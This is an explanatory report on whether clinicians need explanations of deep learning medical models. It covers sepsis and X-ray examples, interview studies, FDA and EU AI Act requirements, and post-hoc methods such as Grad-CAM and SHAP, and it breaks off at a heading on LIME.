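# Explaining deep learning in medical decisions: what clinicians need and whether hybrid symbolic models provide it

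## Medical prediction models and what it means to explain one

A medical prediction model is a computer program that takes data about a patient, such as a scan or blood results, and estimates something a clinician wants to know, such as whether a disease is present or how likely the patient is to get worse in the next few hours. Many of these models use deep learning. Programmers build a network of simple calculating units, stacked in layers, and a training procedure adjusts the network until its answers fit a large collection of past cases, so programmers don't write the rules that connect the data to the answer. The result can be accurate and still be a black-box model, meaning that people cannot follow how it gets from input to output, because it is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret.

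The range of medical AI systems is growing. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, describe models that estimate risk or detect disease, language models that summarise records and help with diagnosis, and agents that carry out several steps of a task. In this field, an explanation is an account of why a model produced a particular output or how it produces outputs in general. Researchers disagree about whether clinicians need explanations and which kinds of model can provide true ones.

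### From an X-ray to a probability

CheXNet, a network that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays, dates from 2017, which is old for the field. But it is simple enough to follow, and other researchers later rebuilt it and learned a good deal about its faults. According to *CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017), software first shrinks the X-ray to 224 by 224 pixels, or about 50,000 points. The brightness values then pass through 121 layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, which are numbers fixed during training, adds up the products and passes the results on. The last layer produces one number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability of pneumonia.

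Training sets the network's weights. The team started with a network that already classified everyday photographs, then trained it on 98,637 X-rays with labels that software had extracted from radiologists' reports. After every 16 images, the procedure compared the network's outputs with the labels and adjusted each weight in the direction that reduced the error. Nobody described to the network what pneumonia looks like. Because only about 1.2 percent of the images were labeled as pneumonia, the error formula counted each positive case roughly eighty times as much as a negative one.

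On 420 test X-rays, CheXNet had an F1 score of 0.435, against an average of 0.387 for four radiologists, though one of the four scored higher than CheXNet. The F1 score combines the share of cases a reader finds with the share of the reader's positive calls that are right. CheXNet also produced a saliency map, a heat map over the image marking the regions said to have influenced the output.

Newer imaging models are much larger. The two versions of *Med-AR* (2026), a chest X-ray system, are labelled 2B and 8B, which usually means two and eight billion weights. The output can be just as brief. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reports on MASAI, a Swedish screening trial in which a commercial system gave each mammogram a cancer risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms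 that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The system also marked suspicious findings on the image, according to Lund University's account of the trial.

### From a hospital record to an alert

*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) presents COMPOSER, which uses numbers from the patient's electronic record to predict sepsis, a runaway response to infection that damages the organs. COMPOSER uses 40 variables, including heart rate, temperature, white cell count and age, and updates them every hour.

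The first step gives older measurements less weight. Before training, a 24-hour-old value has about 54 percent of the weight of a current one, and training then adjusts the rate of decay for each variable. A layer of 40 units condenses the result, and the program compares it with stored examples from patients who did and did not develop sepsis. If the new patient resembles either group, another layer of 25 units computes a risk score between 0 and 1. If not, the program outputs "indeterminate" instead of a score, which happened in roughly 20 percent of the hourly checks on patients without sepsis and 8 percent of those on patients with it.

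Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, introduced the sepsis prediction model COMPOSER in two San Diego emergency departments. When a patient's score crossed a threshold, the next nurse to open the chart saw an alert with the risk and the model's "top reasons". These reasons were a feature attribution, which gives each input variable a number for how much it raised or lowered the output. The nurse could respond that there was no suspicion of infection, that treatment was under way, or that they would notify a doctor immediately. Nurses chose the last option in more than half of cases. In the five months after launch, 9.5 percent of sepsis patients died in hospital, compared with 11.4 percent in a statistical projection from earlier months. The study had no randomised comparison group, and only one of the two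 hospitals showed a significant fall in deaths. The developers have since added a language model, described in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, that considers alternative diagnoses when COMPOSER's score falls in an uncertain range.

### Measuring performance

Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom the model flags. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag. AUC, short for area under the curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

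The San Diego team set COMPOSER's threshold to reach 80 percent sensitivity. Earlier tests at that level suggested that only about one alert in five would be correct. Patients without sepsis far outnumber those with it, so even a low false-positive rate produces many false alarms. In the Swedish mammography trial, specificity was 98.5 percent both with and without AI, according to the clinical reference service epocrates.

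A high AUC can mislead because a model may perform worse on data from other hospitals. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, rebuilt CheXNet and trained it on pooled X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health. Its AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. When the team chose cut-offs that caught at least 95 percent of the pneumonias, specificity was 71 percent on the pooled X-rays and 23 percent on those from Indiana.

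The likely cause was that 34.2 percent of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia and only 1.2 percent of the others did. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network could identify which of the two hospitals an image came from more than 99.9 percent of the time, partly from a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. The hospital was a data shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has no medical bearing. The Indiana test was an external validation, which means testing a model on patients from places or periods not used in its development.

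### Why the weights are not reasons

Reading a simple risk score can reveal such a shortcut. If a score adds two points for age over 65 and three for low blood pressure, a doctor can see why a patient scored high and dispute the points given for either factor. The rebuilt CheXNet has 6,963,081 weights, which a doctor can't read this way. Medical guidelines recommend that modellers name every variable and publish its coefficient, a degree of transparency that Zech and colleagues call "fundamentally incompatible with deep learning".

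The weights in a deep network are numerous, and they are also hard to interpret individually. Almost every weight multiplies the output of another unit, and that output is a mixture of many earlier ones, so no one could state what the weight means without describing much of the network. Even COMPOSER, whose small layers imply only a few thousand weights, needs a separate calculation to produce a readable list of reasons. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that even developers, who design the training process, in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms that come out of it.

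Single units are no easier to interpret than single weights, because many respond to several unrelated things. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) gives the usual explanation, which is that a network has more features to represent than it has units, so it spreads each feature over many units and uses each unit for many features. Some units respond to only one thing, perhaps because common or important features get their own units.

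Researchers have begun to separate these mixtures. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to re-express the internal numbers of two image models as a larger set of features, few of them active at once. They had a language model describe the hundred features that looked clearest in each model. A separate run of the same language model then picked the right description out of five for 83 features in one image model and 70 in the other, where guessing would have got 20. This is real progress, but the features represented things like scan type and body part, which fall far short of the reasons for a diagnosis. The scans also showed normal anatomy, and no radiologist checked the descriptions.

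### What makes a decision high-stakes

The debate over explanations concerns decisions where a mistake can cause serious, irreversible harm, rather than routine tasks such as sorting a list of appointments. A missed case of sepsis, which kills an estimated 11 million people a year, can be fatal, and a false diagnosis of breast cancer can lead to an unnecessary mastectomy.

An explanation also has to be quick to read. Fluids and antibiotics do more good the earlier a sepsis patient gets them, and in one emergency department COMPOSER's alarm came a median of 2.1 hours before the first order for antibiotics. Boussina and colleagues note that a doctor there may have 15 to 20 patients at once, so an explanation that takes ten minutes to study is of little use.

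Finally, radiologists remain professionally accountable for their judgments, even where hospitals and manufacturers may share the legal liability, according to *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists by Durak, Bagci and colleagues. The person accountable for a decision often cannot see how the model produced the output that informed it.

### One patient or the whole model, and for whom

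Explaining why a model flagged a particular patient is different from explaining how it works in general, and a good explanation of one may be useless for the other. COMPOSER's alert lists the variables that raised the score of the nurse's patient. Its developers also charted the leading variables across patients in the hours before sepsis began, and found temperature, white cell count and heart rate near the top. This reassured them that the model was using sensible information, but the nurse could not use the chart to find out why a patient with a normal temperature had set off the alarm. Nor could she use her list to check whether the model treats other patients sensibly.

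What counts as an answer also depends on the audience. Developers look for faults across thousands of cases. Zech and colleagues found that a network could separate Mount Sinai's emergency X-rays from its ward X-rays without error. They had to go through the images to learn that the two departments used different manufacturers' machines, one of which stored its pictures with black and white reversed. A clinician has one patient and wants to know whether to act. Patients may get more from a comparison with a similar case, or from hearing what would have changed the result, than from a chart of variables. Regulators ask about the product as a whole, including its intended use, performance and limits, and may not need to know its inner workings.

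### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it describes what determined the model's output. It can be plausible, meaning that a clinician finds it convincing, without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, criticized researchers for confusing the two properties, which still happens.

Suppose a model puts the probability of pneumonia on a man's chest X-ray at 91 percent. When the developers cover a cloudy patch in the lower right lung, the figure does not change. When they cover a metal marker in the corner, it drops to 12 percent. Only one ward uses that marker, and pneumonia is common there. A heat map that highlights the cloudy patch would be plausible, because a radiologist would find it convincing, but it would not be faithful, because the prediction did not depend on the patch. A heat map that highlights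 the marker would be faithful because it shows what the prediction depended on, though it would look too absurd to be plausible.

The radiologist, who has not run the experiment, cannot tell that the first map is wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg argue more generally that if people understood the model well enough to judge an explanation's faithfulness by eye, they would not need the explanation. They also warn against assuming that an explanation is faithful because it is useful. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon perform better with the highlights, even though every highlight misrepresents how the system reached its answer.

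Two more of their points apply beyond heat maps. The claim that a model is interpretable by design needs testing like any other. And since any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, perfect faithfulness is probably unattainable, so in practice an explanation should be judged by whether it is faithful enough for its purpose.

### Relying on a model too much or too little

Over-reliance means following a model when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. If the cloudy patch in the invented case is an old scar, the convincing heat map may lead the radiologist to diagnose pneumonia that the man does not have. If he does have pneumonia, the heat map that highlights the marker may lead her to reject an output that is correct only by luck.

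Much over-reliance comes from automation bias, the tendency to lean on a system's output and stop gathering and weighing evidence for oneself. This can happen when the system raises no alarm as well as when it does. Shashikumar and colleagues worry that a patient whose blood tests are missing will get a low score for that reason, and that the score will then reassure staff. One obvious cause of under-reliance is false alarms, because a nurse who has learned that most alerts come to nothing may understandably ignore the next one.

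Four positions compete over what to do about all this:

- Hospitals should keep accurate black-box models and add post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the fact while leaving the model unchanged.
- Hospitals should demand rigorous evidence that a model works on patients like theirs, and do without explanations.
- For high-stakes decisions, hospitals should use only interpretable models, whose whole calculation a person can read and check.
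- Developers should build hybrid (neuro-symbolic) models, which combine a neural network with explicit rules, logic or a structured body of medical knowledge.

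## What clinicians and the law ask of an explanation

Each of the four positions assumes something about what an explanation is for. Researchers have been asking clinicians about this since at least 2019, mostly in small interview studies, and lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have set their own requirements.

### Interviews with clinicians

In an early study, *What Clinicians Want*, Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) interviewed ten clinicians at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. Half were still in specialist training. Each interview lasted 45 to 60 minutes and asked the clinician to imagine an unexpected warning from a model. For intensive care staff, the model warned of an imminent cardiac arrest in a patient who had not worried them. For emergency staff, it ranked an apparently well patient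 as high-risk. The interviewers then asked how they would judge the warning and what else they would want to know.

All ten clinicians wanted to know which clinical variables a prediction was based on, so that they could compare it with their own judgment, especially when the two disagreed. A junior clinician said they could still use a bare number but would give it less weight in a decision than one whose meaning was clear. The clinicians would accept lower accuracy if they could tell why the model fell short, for instance because it had no access to part of the patient's history. Many feared that a new tool would add to alarm fatigue, and some suggested that it should report only results with very high certainty. They considered sensitivity and specificity important when a hospital first adopted a tool, but after that they relied on experience with their own patients, which gave them "a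 sense of when it's working and when it's limited".

The interviewers also asked about showing similar past patients as an explanation. The clinicians thought this could help with a difficult diagnosis but saw little use for it in an emergency. They pointed out that two patients can reach the same outcome by very different routes, so someone would have to decide what "similar" means. Some wanted to see such patients for another reason, to learn how they had been treated and how the treatment had turned out.

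Tonekaboni et al. concluded that clinicians see an explanation mainly as a way to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. This is in some ways more demanding than understanding a machine, since the explanation has to make sense to a third person. The sample was small and came from one children's hospital, and the participants already knew about machine learning and were responding to imagined tools.

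An Australian team later interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses in intensive care, showing them the output of a real algorithm (Rahman, 2026, *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*). The algorithm predicts, up to eight hours ahead, that a patient's vital signs will set off the hospital's early warning system. The interviewers presented two patients whose deterioration it had predicted correctly. For each patient, two post-hoc methods had each listed the three main factors, and the lists conflicted. In one case, the vital sign that triggered the alarm was the top factor on one list but missing from the other. In the other case, both lists included the vital sign that triggered the alarm but ranked it differently.

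The conflicting explanations did not much trouble the clinicians, provided that the alert was accurate. That is reasonable when they know the alert is accurate, but at the bedside they do not know this yet. The exercise included no false alerts, so it could not show how the same clinicians would respond to two conflicting explanations of a wrong prediction.

Half of the participants in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* wanted explanations that matched their own way of thinking. A senior neonatal doctor preferred one method because "it fits with my ground truth", which is a judgement of whether the explanation is plausible, not whether it is faithful to the model. Four participants said a plausible explanation could challenge their view as well as reinforce it. Six thought the need for explanation depended on how complicated the case was. One nurse said a forecast of when a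 bed would become free needs little explaining, unlike a diagnosis of pneumonia in a patient who might instead have chronic lung disease. The study also found that explanations matter most while staff are learning to trust a tool and less once they are used to it.

Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2025), in *Clinicians' Voice*, asked clinicians about their general hopes and worries before testing any particular tool. Most welcomed AI in clinical practice but were concerned about how it would fit into their work and affect their relationships with patients. The interviews also suggested that training was necessary for success. *Clinicians' Voice* reviews a 2023 study by Naiseh and others in which practitioners wanted to know what data a model had learned from and how recent it was. Those practitioners also worried about extra work and asked for guidance on how to interpret the explanations.

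Clinicians and the people who build these systems have different priorities. In *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The experts emphasised technical characteristics and performance figures, while the clinicians wanted to know how to use and act on an output within their existing routines. The clinicians also reported having little legal or organisational support when a system was uncertain or wrong, and changing the display would not provide that support.

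### Differences between specialties, and between doctors and patients

Specialties want different explanations partly because they have different amounts of time. An emergency doctor wants a few variables that direct her attention, while a pathologist examining a slide has time to ask about the tool itself. In earlier interviews, which *Clinicians' Voice* also reviews, pathologists were interested in a tool's general properties and training data. The material each specialty examines also matters. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, a 2026 review, a doctor performing an endoscopy may need to see where a lesion is and which features point to competing diagnoses, while a pathologist may need evidence traceable to the shape and structure of the tissue. This is the reviewers' judgment, not a survey result, but it is consistent with the interviews.

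Patients may want different explanations from clinicians. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a news report, describes a study that used clinical scenarios to compare physicians with people standing in for patients. Both groups valued causal explanations, which state what caused a result, and mechanistic ones, which describe the process behind it. The patients' stand-ins reported significantly higher satisfaction with counterfactual explanations, which state what would have to change for the result to be different. This may be because a counterfactual can suggest something to do. However, people imagining an illness may answer differently from people who have one, and people can be satisfied with an explanation without understanding it.

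Some patients do not want an explanation. In *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, a 2026 study using focus groups and interviews, one patient said of his doctor's use of AI, "It's his tool, he doesn't need to tell me." Another wanted to be told, so that he could bear in mind that AI had influenced the doctor's opinion. Some physicians thought that respect for a patient's autonomy required disclosure, while others doubted that disclosure had any value.

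### Why stated wishes are a weak guide

In surveys, almost all clinicians say they want explanations, but they can still be misled by bad ones. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians, 88 percent of whom agreed that it was important for AI to explain its diagnosis. They preferred a box around the suspicious area combined with a written report, which they rated above the other formats for understandability, completeness, speed and applicability. Yet across all the formats, half of the participants trusted false diagnoses.

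Clinicians' preferences can also conflict. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, a 2026 study in acute care, 11 participants viewed pairs of mock alerts. Seven preferred a thorough explanation with a link to the research evidence over a short recommendation, and every respondent stressed the importance of explainability. But eight preferred the alert that did not mention AI, although a full explanation would normally mention it. The alerts in each pair differed in several ways at once, so these numbers cannot show which feature participants liked.

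Some evidence suggests that the explanations clinicians ask for do not help them. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that primary care providers diagnosing skin disease did best with a prediction without an explanation. The interviews are therefore better evidence of the tasks clinicians face than of which display would improve their work.

### Six needs

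Read in this way, the studies support a list of six needs. An approach to explanation can meet some of them and fail others.

1. **See which findings drove the output.** All ten clinicians in Toronto asked for this.
2. **Check those findings against the patient.** Tonekaboni and colleagues concluded that users should be able to test an output against their own medical knowledge, and the Australian participants did so when they compared the lists of factors with the vital signs.
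3. **Know how sure the model is and where it fails.** The Toronto clinicians wanted a certainty score and a warning when the model lacked relevant information. Medical experts in *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025) also wanted to know the quality of the prediction.
4. **Learn what to do, or what would change the answer.** The Dutch clinicians wanted guidance on acting, and the patients' stand-ins in the November study liked counterfactuals.
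5. **Correct or override the model.** The Dutch clinicians lacked support for dealing with errors, and ten of the 11 participants in the acute-care study preferred an alert that they could opt into over one that they had to opt out of.
6. **Account for the decision to patients, colleagues and courts.** The Toronto interviews cover patients and colleagues. *Understanding the Impact of Physicians’ Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, discussed below, covers courts.

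The evidence for these needs is uneven. Interviewees said a great deal about the variables behind a prediction and much less about correcting a model, a need listed here partly because of European law. The need to account for a decision is well supported, but an AI-generated explanation may not be the right way to meet it. The experts in *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* said they would rather not use such explanations with colleagues.

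The main source on the legal side is *Understanding the Impact of Physicians’ Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025), an interview study on explainable AI (XAI). It concludes that physicians need contextual information alongside a recommendation to help them manage their legal risk. It also recommends that designers consider how medical documentation and requests for audits might end up in a legal case. A display that helps a doctor make a decision may therefore later become evidence about that decision.

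### The six needs at one bedside

Suppose a 70-year-old woman comes to an emergency department with a broken wrist after a fall. She takes prednisone, a steroid, for arthritis. Her nurse opens the chart and finds a sepsis alert with a risk score of 0.71. The alert lists three reasons: a heart rate of 118, a breathing rate of 24 and a white cell count of 16,000, well above normal. The woman's temperature is normal.

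The list meets the need to see what drove the score only if it is faithful. A sepsis model can learn that patients often have sepsis when a doctor has already ordered blood cultures. If such an order, and not the heart rate, had raised this woman's score, the nurse would mistake a colleague's suspicion for independent evidence, and nothing on the screen would reveal the mistake.

Next she checks the reasons against the patient. Pain can raise the heart rate and quicken breathing, and prednisone can raise the white cell count, so all three findings could have causes other than infection, and the model may not take those causes into account. But prednisone also makes infections more likely and can suppress a fever, so the normal temperature is less reassuring. An infection might also have caused the fall.

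A score of 0.71 does not necessarily mean a 71 percent chance of sepsis. If only about one alert in five is correct, as COMPOSER's developers expected of their system, the chance is much lower. To judge how far to trust the score, the nurse would want to know how the model performs on patients who take steroids, and whether it calculated this score without a blood test result it normally uses.

She also has to decide what to do next, so a useful alert might propose testing blood and urine for infection and rechecking the heart rate after pain relief. It might add that the score would fall below the threshold if the heart rate were 95. This last statement is easy to misuse, because a beta-blocker, a drug that slows the heart, would lower the score as surely as pain relief would, without treating an infection. CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI*, from a British research hub on causality in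 healthcare AI, similarly warns that when low blood pressure heads the list of factors in a sepsis prediction, clinicians may infer a causal relationship that the explanation does not support.

To override the alert, the nurse needs a way to indicate that she does not suspect an infection, as COMPOSER's users had. She would need more than that to correct the model: a way to enter that prednisone explains the white cell count, and then see the score without that count. An override deals with only one alert, so if the model does not change, the same patient may well set off another an hour later.

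Finally, suppose the doctor waits for the urine test before giving antibiotics. She has to explain to the woman why a broken wrist calls for a urine test, and to the doctor on the next shift why a sepsis alert is unresolved. If the woman becomes gravely ill overnight, a court may ask why the doctor waited. She will then need a record of the alert as it appeared at 2:10, with its reasons and her response. If the reasons were unfaithful, her notes will rebut three findings that had little effect on the score.

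Only part of this requires access to the model's workings. A hospital can test the model on its own records to learn how often the alerts are wrong, including for patients on steroids. However, the nurse cannot learn from such a test why this woman scored 0.71.

### The United States: reviewing the basis of a recommendation

Under American law, explanations help determine whether software is a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device, and therefore from the device rules that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces. The agency gives its current interpretation of the law in its guidance document *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it issued on 6 January and revised on 29 January.

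The law excludes software from its definition of a medical device only if the software meets all four criteria. According to the transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), the software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings, must work with ordinary medical information, and must support a health professional's decision without directing it. The fourth criterion, which concerns explanation, is that the software must let the professional "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on it.

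The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by explaining the software in plain language. They should state its purpose, its intended users and patients, and the data it needs, and summarise how the algorithm works, what data they used to develop it and how it performed in validation studies. The output should also present relevant facts about the individual patient and point out missing or unexpected data. The FDA adds that it helps to show how the logic applied to that patient.

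None of this requires a model that people can read in full, so a black-box model could in principle meet these requirements. The FDA lists AI and machine learning among the approaches that a developer may summarise, and it asks for the same background information however complex or secret the software is.

In one example in the guidance, a program reads a woman's medical record, including her latest mammography report, and suggests follow-up options. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, and the doctor has plenty of time to consider the result. The program still counts as a device because the doctor cannot tell which information it used, whether the training data resemble her patients or which key variables influenced the recommendation. These gaps closely match the first three needs on the list. The guidance offers much less on counterfactuals or on correcting a model.

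The FDA says that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision does not meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review anything. It adds that automation bias increases under time pressure. Its examples of devices include alarms for sepsis and stroke, so a sepsis alert in the emergency department would still be a device even if it came with a perfect explanation. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, the agency still has not defined "time critical". Software that analyses X-rays or other scans fails the first criterion, with or without a heat map.

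The fourth criterion does not create a right to an explanation. Software that fails it can still be sold, subject to the FDA's requirements for devices. The guidance does not require device makers to give reasons for individual outputs, and it is not binding, so developers may satisfy the statute in other ways. In effect, the law gives developers a reason to explain tools that use text and numbers for less urgent decisions, and leaves tools that analyze scans or are used in emergencies to the FDA's review of safety and effectiveness.

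### The European Union: Articles 13, 14 and 86

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes duties on developers and hospitals, but they are looser than many researchers believe. The Act contains no general rule that AI systems used in clinical practice must explain their reasoning to users, although *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, a 2025 comparison of explanation methods for predicting hospitalisation, states that all such systems will have to do so.

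The EU AI Act places its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems, and two groups of these matter in medicine. The first is AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and needs an outside body's assessment under EU device law. This group includes most diagnostic software. The second is the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include systems for triaging emergency patients. In Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a consolidated text of the Act with this year's amendments, three articles relate to explanation.

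| Article | What it requires | What it does not require | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13, transparency | Developers must make a high-risk system transparent enough for hospitals to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Instructions must cover purpose, accuracy and known risks. | A readable model, or reasons for every output | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses; 2 August 2028 for medical devices |
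| 14, human oversight | Developers must enable the people in charge to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output and stop the system. | Access to the model's calculation, or a way to correct it | The same dates as Article 13 |
| 86, right to an explanation | The hospital must explain, to a person whom a decision significantly and adversely affects, what role the system played and the main elements of the decision. | An account of the model's inner workings | Originally 2 August 2026, but its force before December 2027 is doubtful |

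Article 13 is the most open to interpretation, because developers have to describe a system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output only "where applicable". On one reading, a black-box sepsis model with good instructions and accurate performance figures would comply without giving reasons for any alert. A stricter reading would require some information about how the model produced a score of 0.71, because a nurse could not interpret the score appropriately without it. The obligation does not yet apply, so courts have not had to choose between these readings.

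Article 14 is the provision closest to clinicians' need to override a model. A developer could satisfy much of it with clear warnings, training material and a button that dismisses the alert. But the article also calls for overseers to interpret the output correctly, taking into account any available interpretation tools, and a hospital may find it hard to show that staff can do this if the model gives them only a number.

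In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems. The delay was meant to ensure that the necessary standards and support measures are in place, according to a summary by the European Parliament. For medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2028, according to a table in Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. A high-risk system already on the market when the obligations begin generally comes under them only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline. A black-box device could therefore remain in use in some hospitals for years without meeting Article 13.

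Article 86 does the least of the three for most patients, although it sounds the strongest. It covers only the uses in Annex III, so it excludes systems that are high-risk solely because they are medical devices. Its starting date is also open to dispute, because it belongs to a different chapter of the Act from the postponed obligations. The main safeguards on automated decisions in the EU's general data protection law concern decisions made by automated means alone, and in a hospital a clinician usually makes the final decision. If the two imagined tools from the Toronto interviews came into use in Europe, a patient whom the emergency department's triage score sent to the back of the queue might be able to demand an explanation under Article 86, but an intensive care patient whose cardiac arrest alarm never sounded could not.

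## The case for explaining the black box afterwards

The "top reasons" on COMPOSER's sepsis alerts and the heat maps on CheXNet's X-rays are both post-hoc explanations. People who favour this approach argue that if a deep network detects more disease than any model a doctor could read in full, a hospital should use the network and explain each output afterwards. They reason that a missed diagnosis harms patients more than an opaque calculation does.

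Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) made this argument for image models in *Grad-CAM*. They described older rule-based systems as easy to interpret but not very accurate. They also objected that an earlier heat-map method worked only on networks with a particular final stage. Rebuilding a standard network to suit that method raised its error rate on everyday photographs from about 30 to 33 percent. Grad-CAM does not change the network, so it does not reduce its accuracy.

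Explaining a black box afterwards is also practical, because a hospital cannot redesign a product it has bought. Many AI tools now used in radiology are black boxes, according to *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*. Post-hoc methods let someone examine these tools as they are, although some methods need access to the model's weights. According to the same review, there is a strong argument for preferring a readable model where one performs equally well. The case for post-hoc explanation therefore depends on how much more accurate the black box is.

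Explaining a program's reasoning was hardly a problem before deep learning. *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) describes ImageChecker, a mammography program that the FDA approved in 1998. Its programmers wrote rules for finding clusters of at least three bright spots and groups of lines radiating from a common point. Developers of such programs could explain the reasoning in their applications to the regulator because they had written it themselves.

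### Heat maps: Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) is one of the most common ways to make a saliency map. *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools*, a systematic review, found 26 papers on skin cancer tools with explanations. Seventeen used image-based explanations, and seven of those used Grad-CAM.

The method works on the network's last convolutional layer. A convolutional layer passes small pattern detectors across the image, and each detector produces a feature map, a coarse grid that records how strongly its pattern appears in each place. Call the maps A₁, A₂ and so on, and let y be the network's raw score for the diagnosis, before its conversion into a probability. For every cell of every map, Grad-CAM computes the gradient, which is how fast y would rise if the value in that cell rose slightly. It then averages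 the gradients over the Z cells of a map to get a single weight for that map:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

Finally, it multiplies each map by its weight, adds the maps together cell by cell and replaces negative totals with zero, an operation called ReLU:

heat map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ)

Suppose there are only two maps, with weights of 0.5 and −0.2. A cell where the maps have the values 4 and 5 gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 5 = 1. A cell with the values 1 and 5 gets 0.5 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.5, which becomes 0. Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative totals because they want only the places that support the diagnosis, and negative cells probably support another category.

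Software stretches the grid over the image and colours it, usually with red for the highest totals and blue for those near zero. A red region raised the score for this diagnosis more than other regions of the same image did. The colours do not show which regions are diseased or healthy. Software usually scales them to each image's own maximum, so an X-ray with a 3 percent probability of pneumonia can have a patch as red as one in an X-ray with a 91 percent probability. Colour schemes vary, so a map needs a legend.

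The map is coarser than it looks. The grid in Zech and colleagues' rebuilt CheXNet is seven cells by seven, so on an X-ray 40 centimetres wide, each cell is nearly 6 centimetres wide. The smooth outline a radiologist sees on the screen comes from stretching the grid to fit the X-ray.

### Shares of a risk score: SHAP

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) suits models that use clinical variables. It borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payout fairly among players who earned it together. SHAP treats the patient's findings as the players, and the payout is the difference between the model's output for that patient and its output when given none of the findings.

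To calculate a finding's Shapley value, add the findings one at a time, note how much the output changes when this one arrives, and average that change over every possible order. As a formula:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of findings, and v(S) is the model's output given only the findings in S. The sum runs over every set S that leaves out finding i, and the first bracket gives the share of orders in which exactly the findings in S come before i.

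Suppose a model estimates a patient's risk of sepsis from two findings, high lactate and low blood pressure. Lactate is a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. The model estimates the risk at 10 percent with neither finding, 25 percent with high lactate alone, 20 percent with low blood pressure alone and 50 percent with both. The two findings can be added in only two orders, lactate first or blood pressure first.

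| Order | Points added by high lactate | Points added by low blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate first | 25 − 10 = 15 | 50 − 25 = 25 |
| Blood pressure first | 50 − 20 = 30 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| Average | 22.5 | 17.5 |

The two values add up to 40 points, the full difference between 10 and 50 percent. SHAP is attractive because it leaves no part of the score unexplained, but the list doesn't show how the findings interact. Separately, they would add 15 and 10 points. The other 15 arise only because the patient has both, and SHAP divides these equally between the two findings. A doctor who reads 17.5 as the effect of low blood pressure would expect the risk without it to be 32.5 percent, but the model's estimate would be 25 percent.

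Real models use more findings. COMPOSER's 40 variables form more than a trillion possible sets, so software for a model of that size has to estimate the values or use a shortcut that suits the type of model. Most models also need a value for every variable, so the software usually replaces an omitted finding with values from other patients, and choosing different patients can change the explanation.

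### Local surrogate models: LIME

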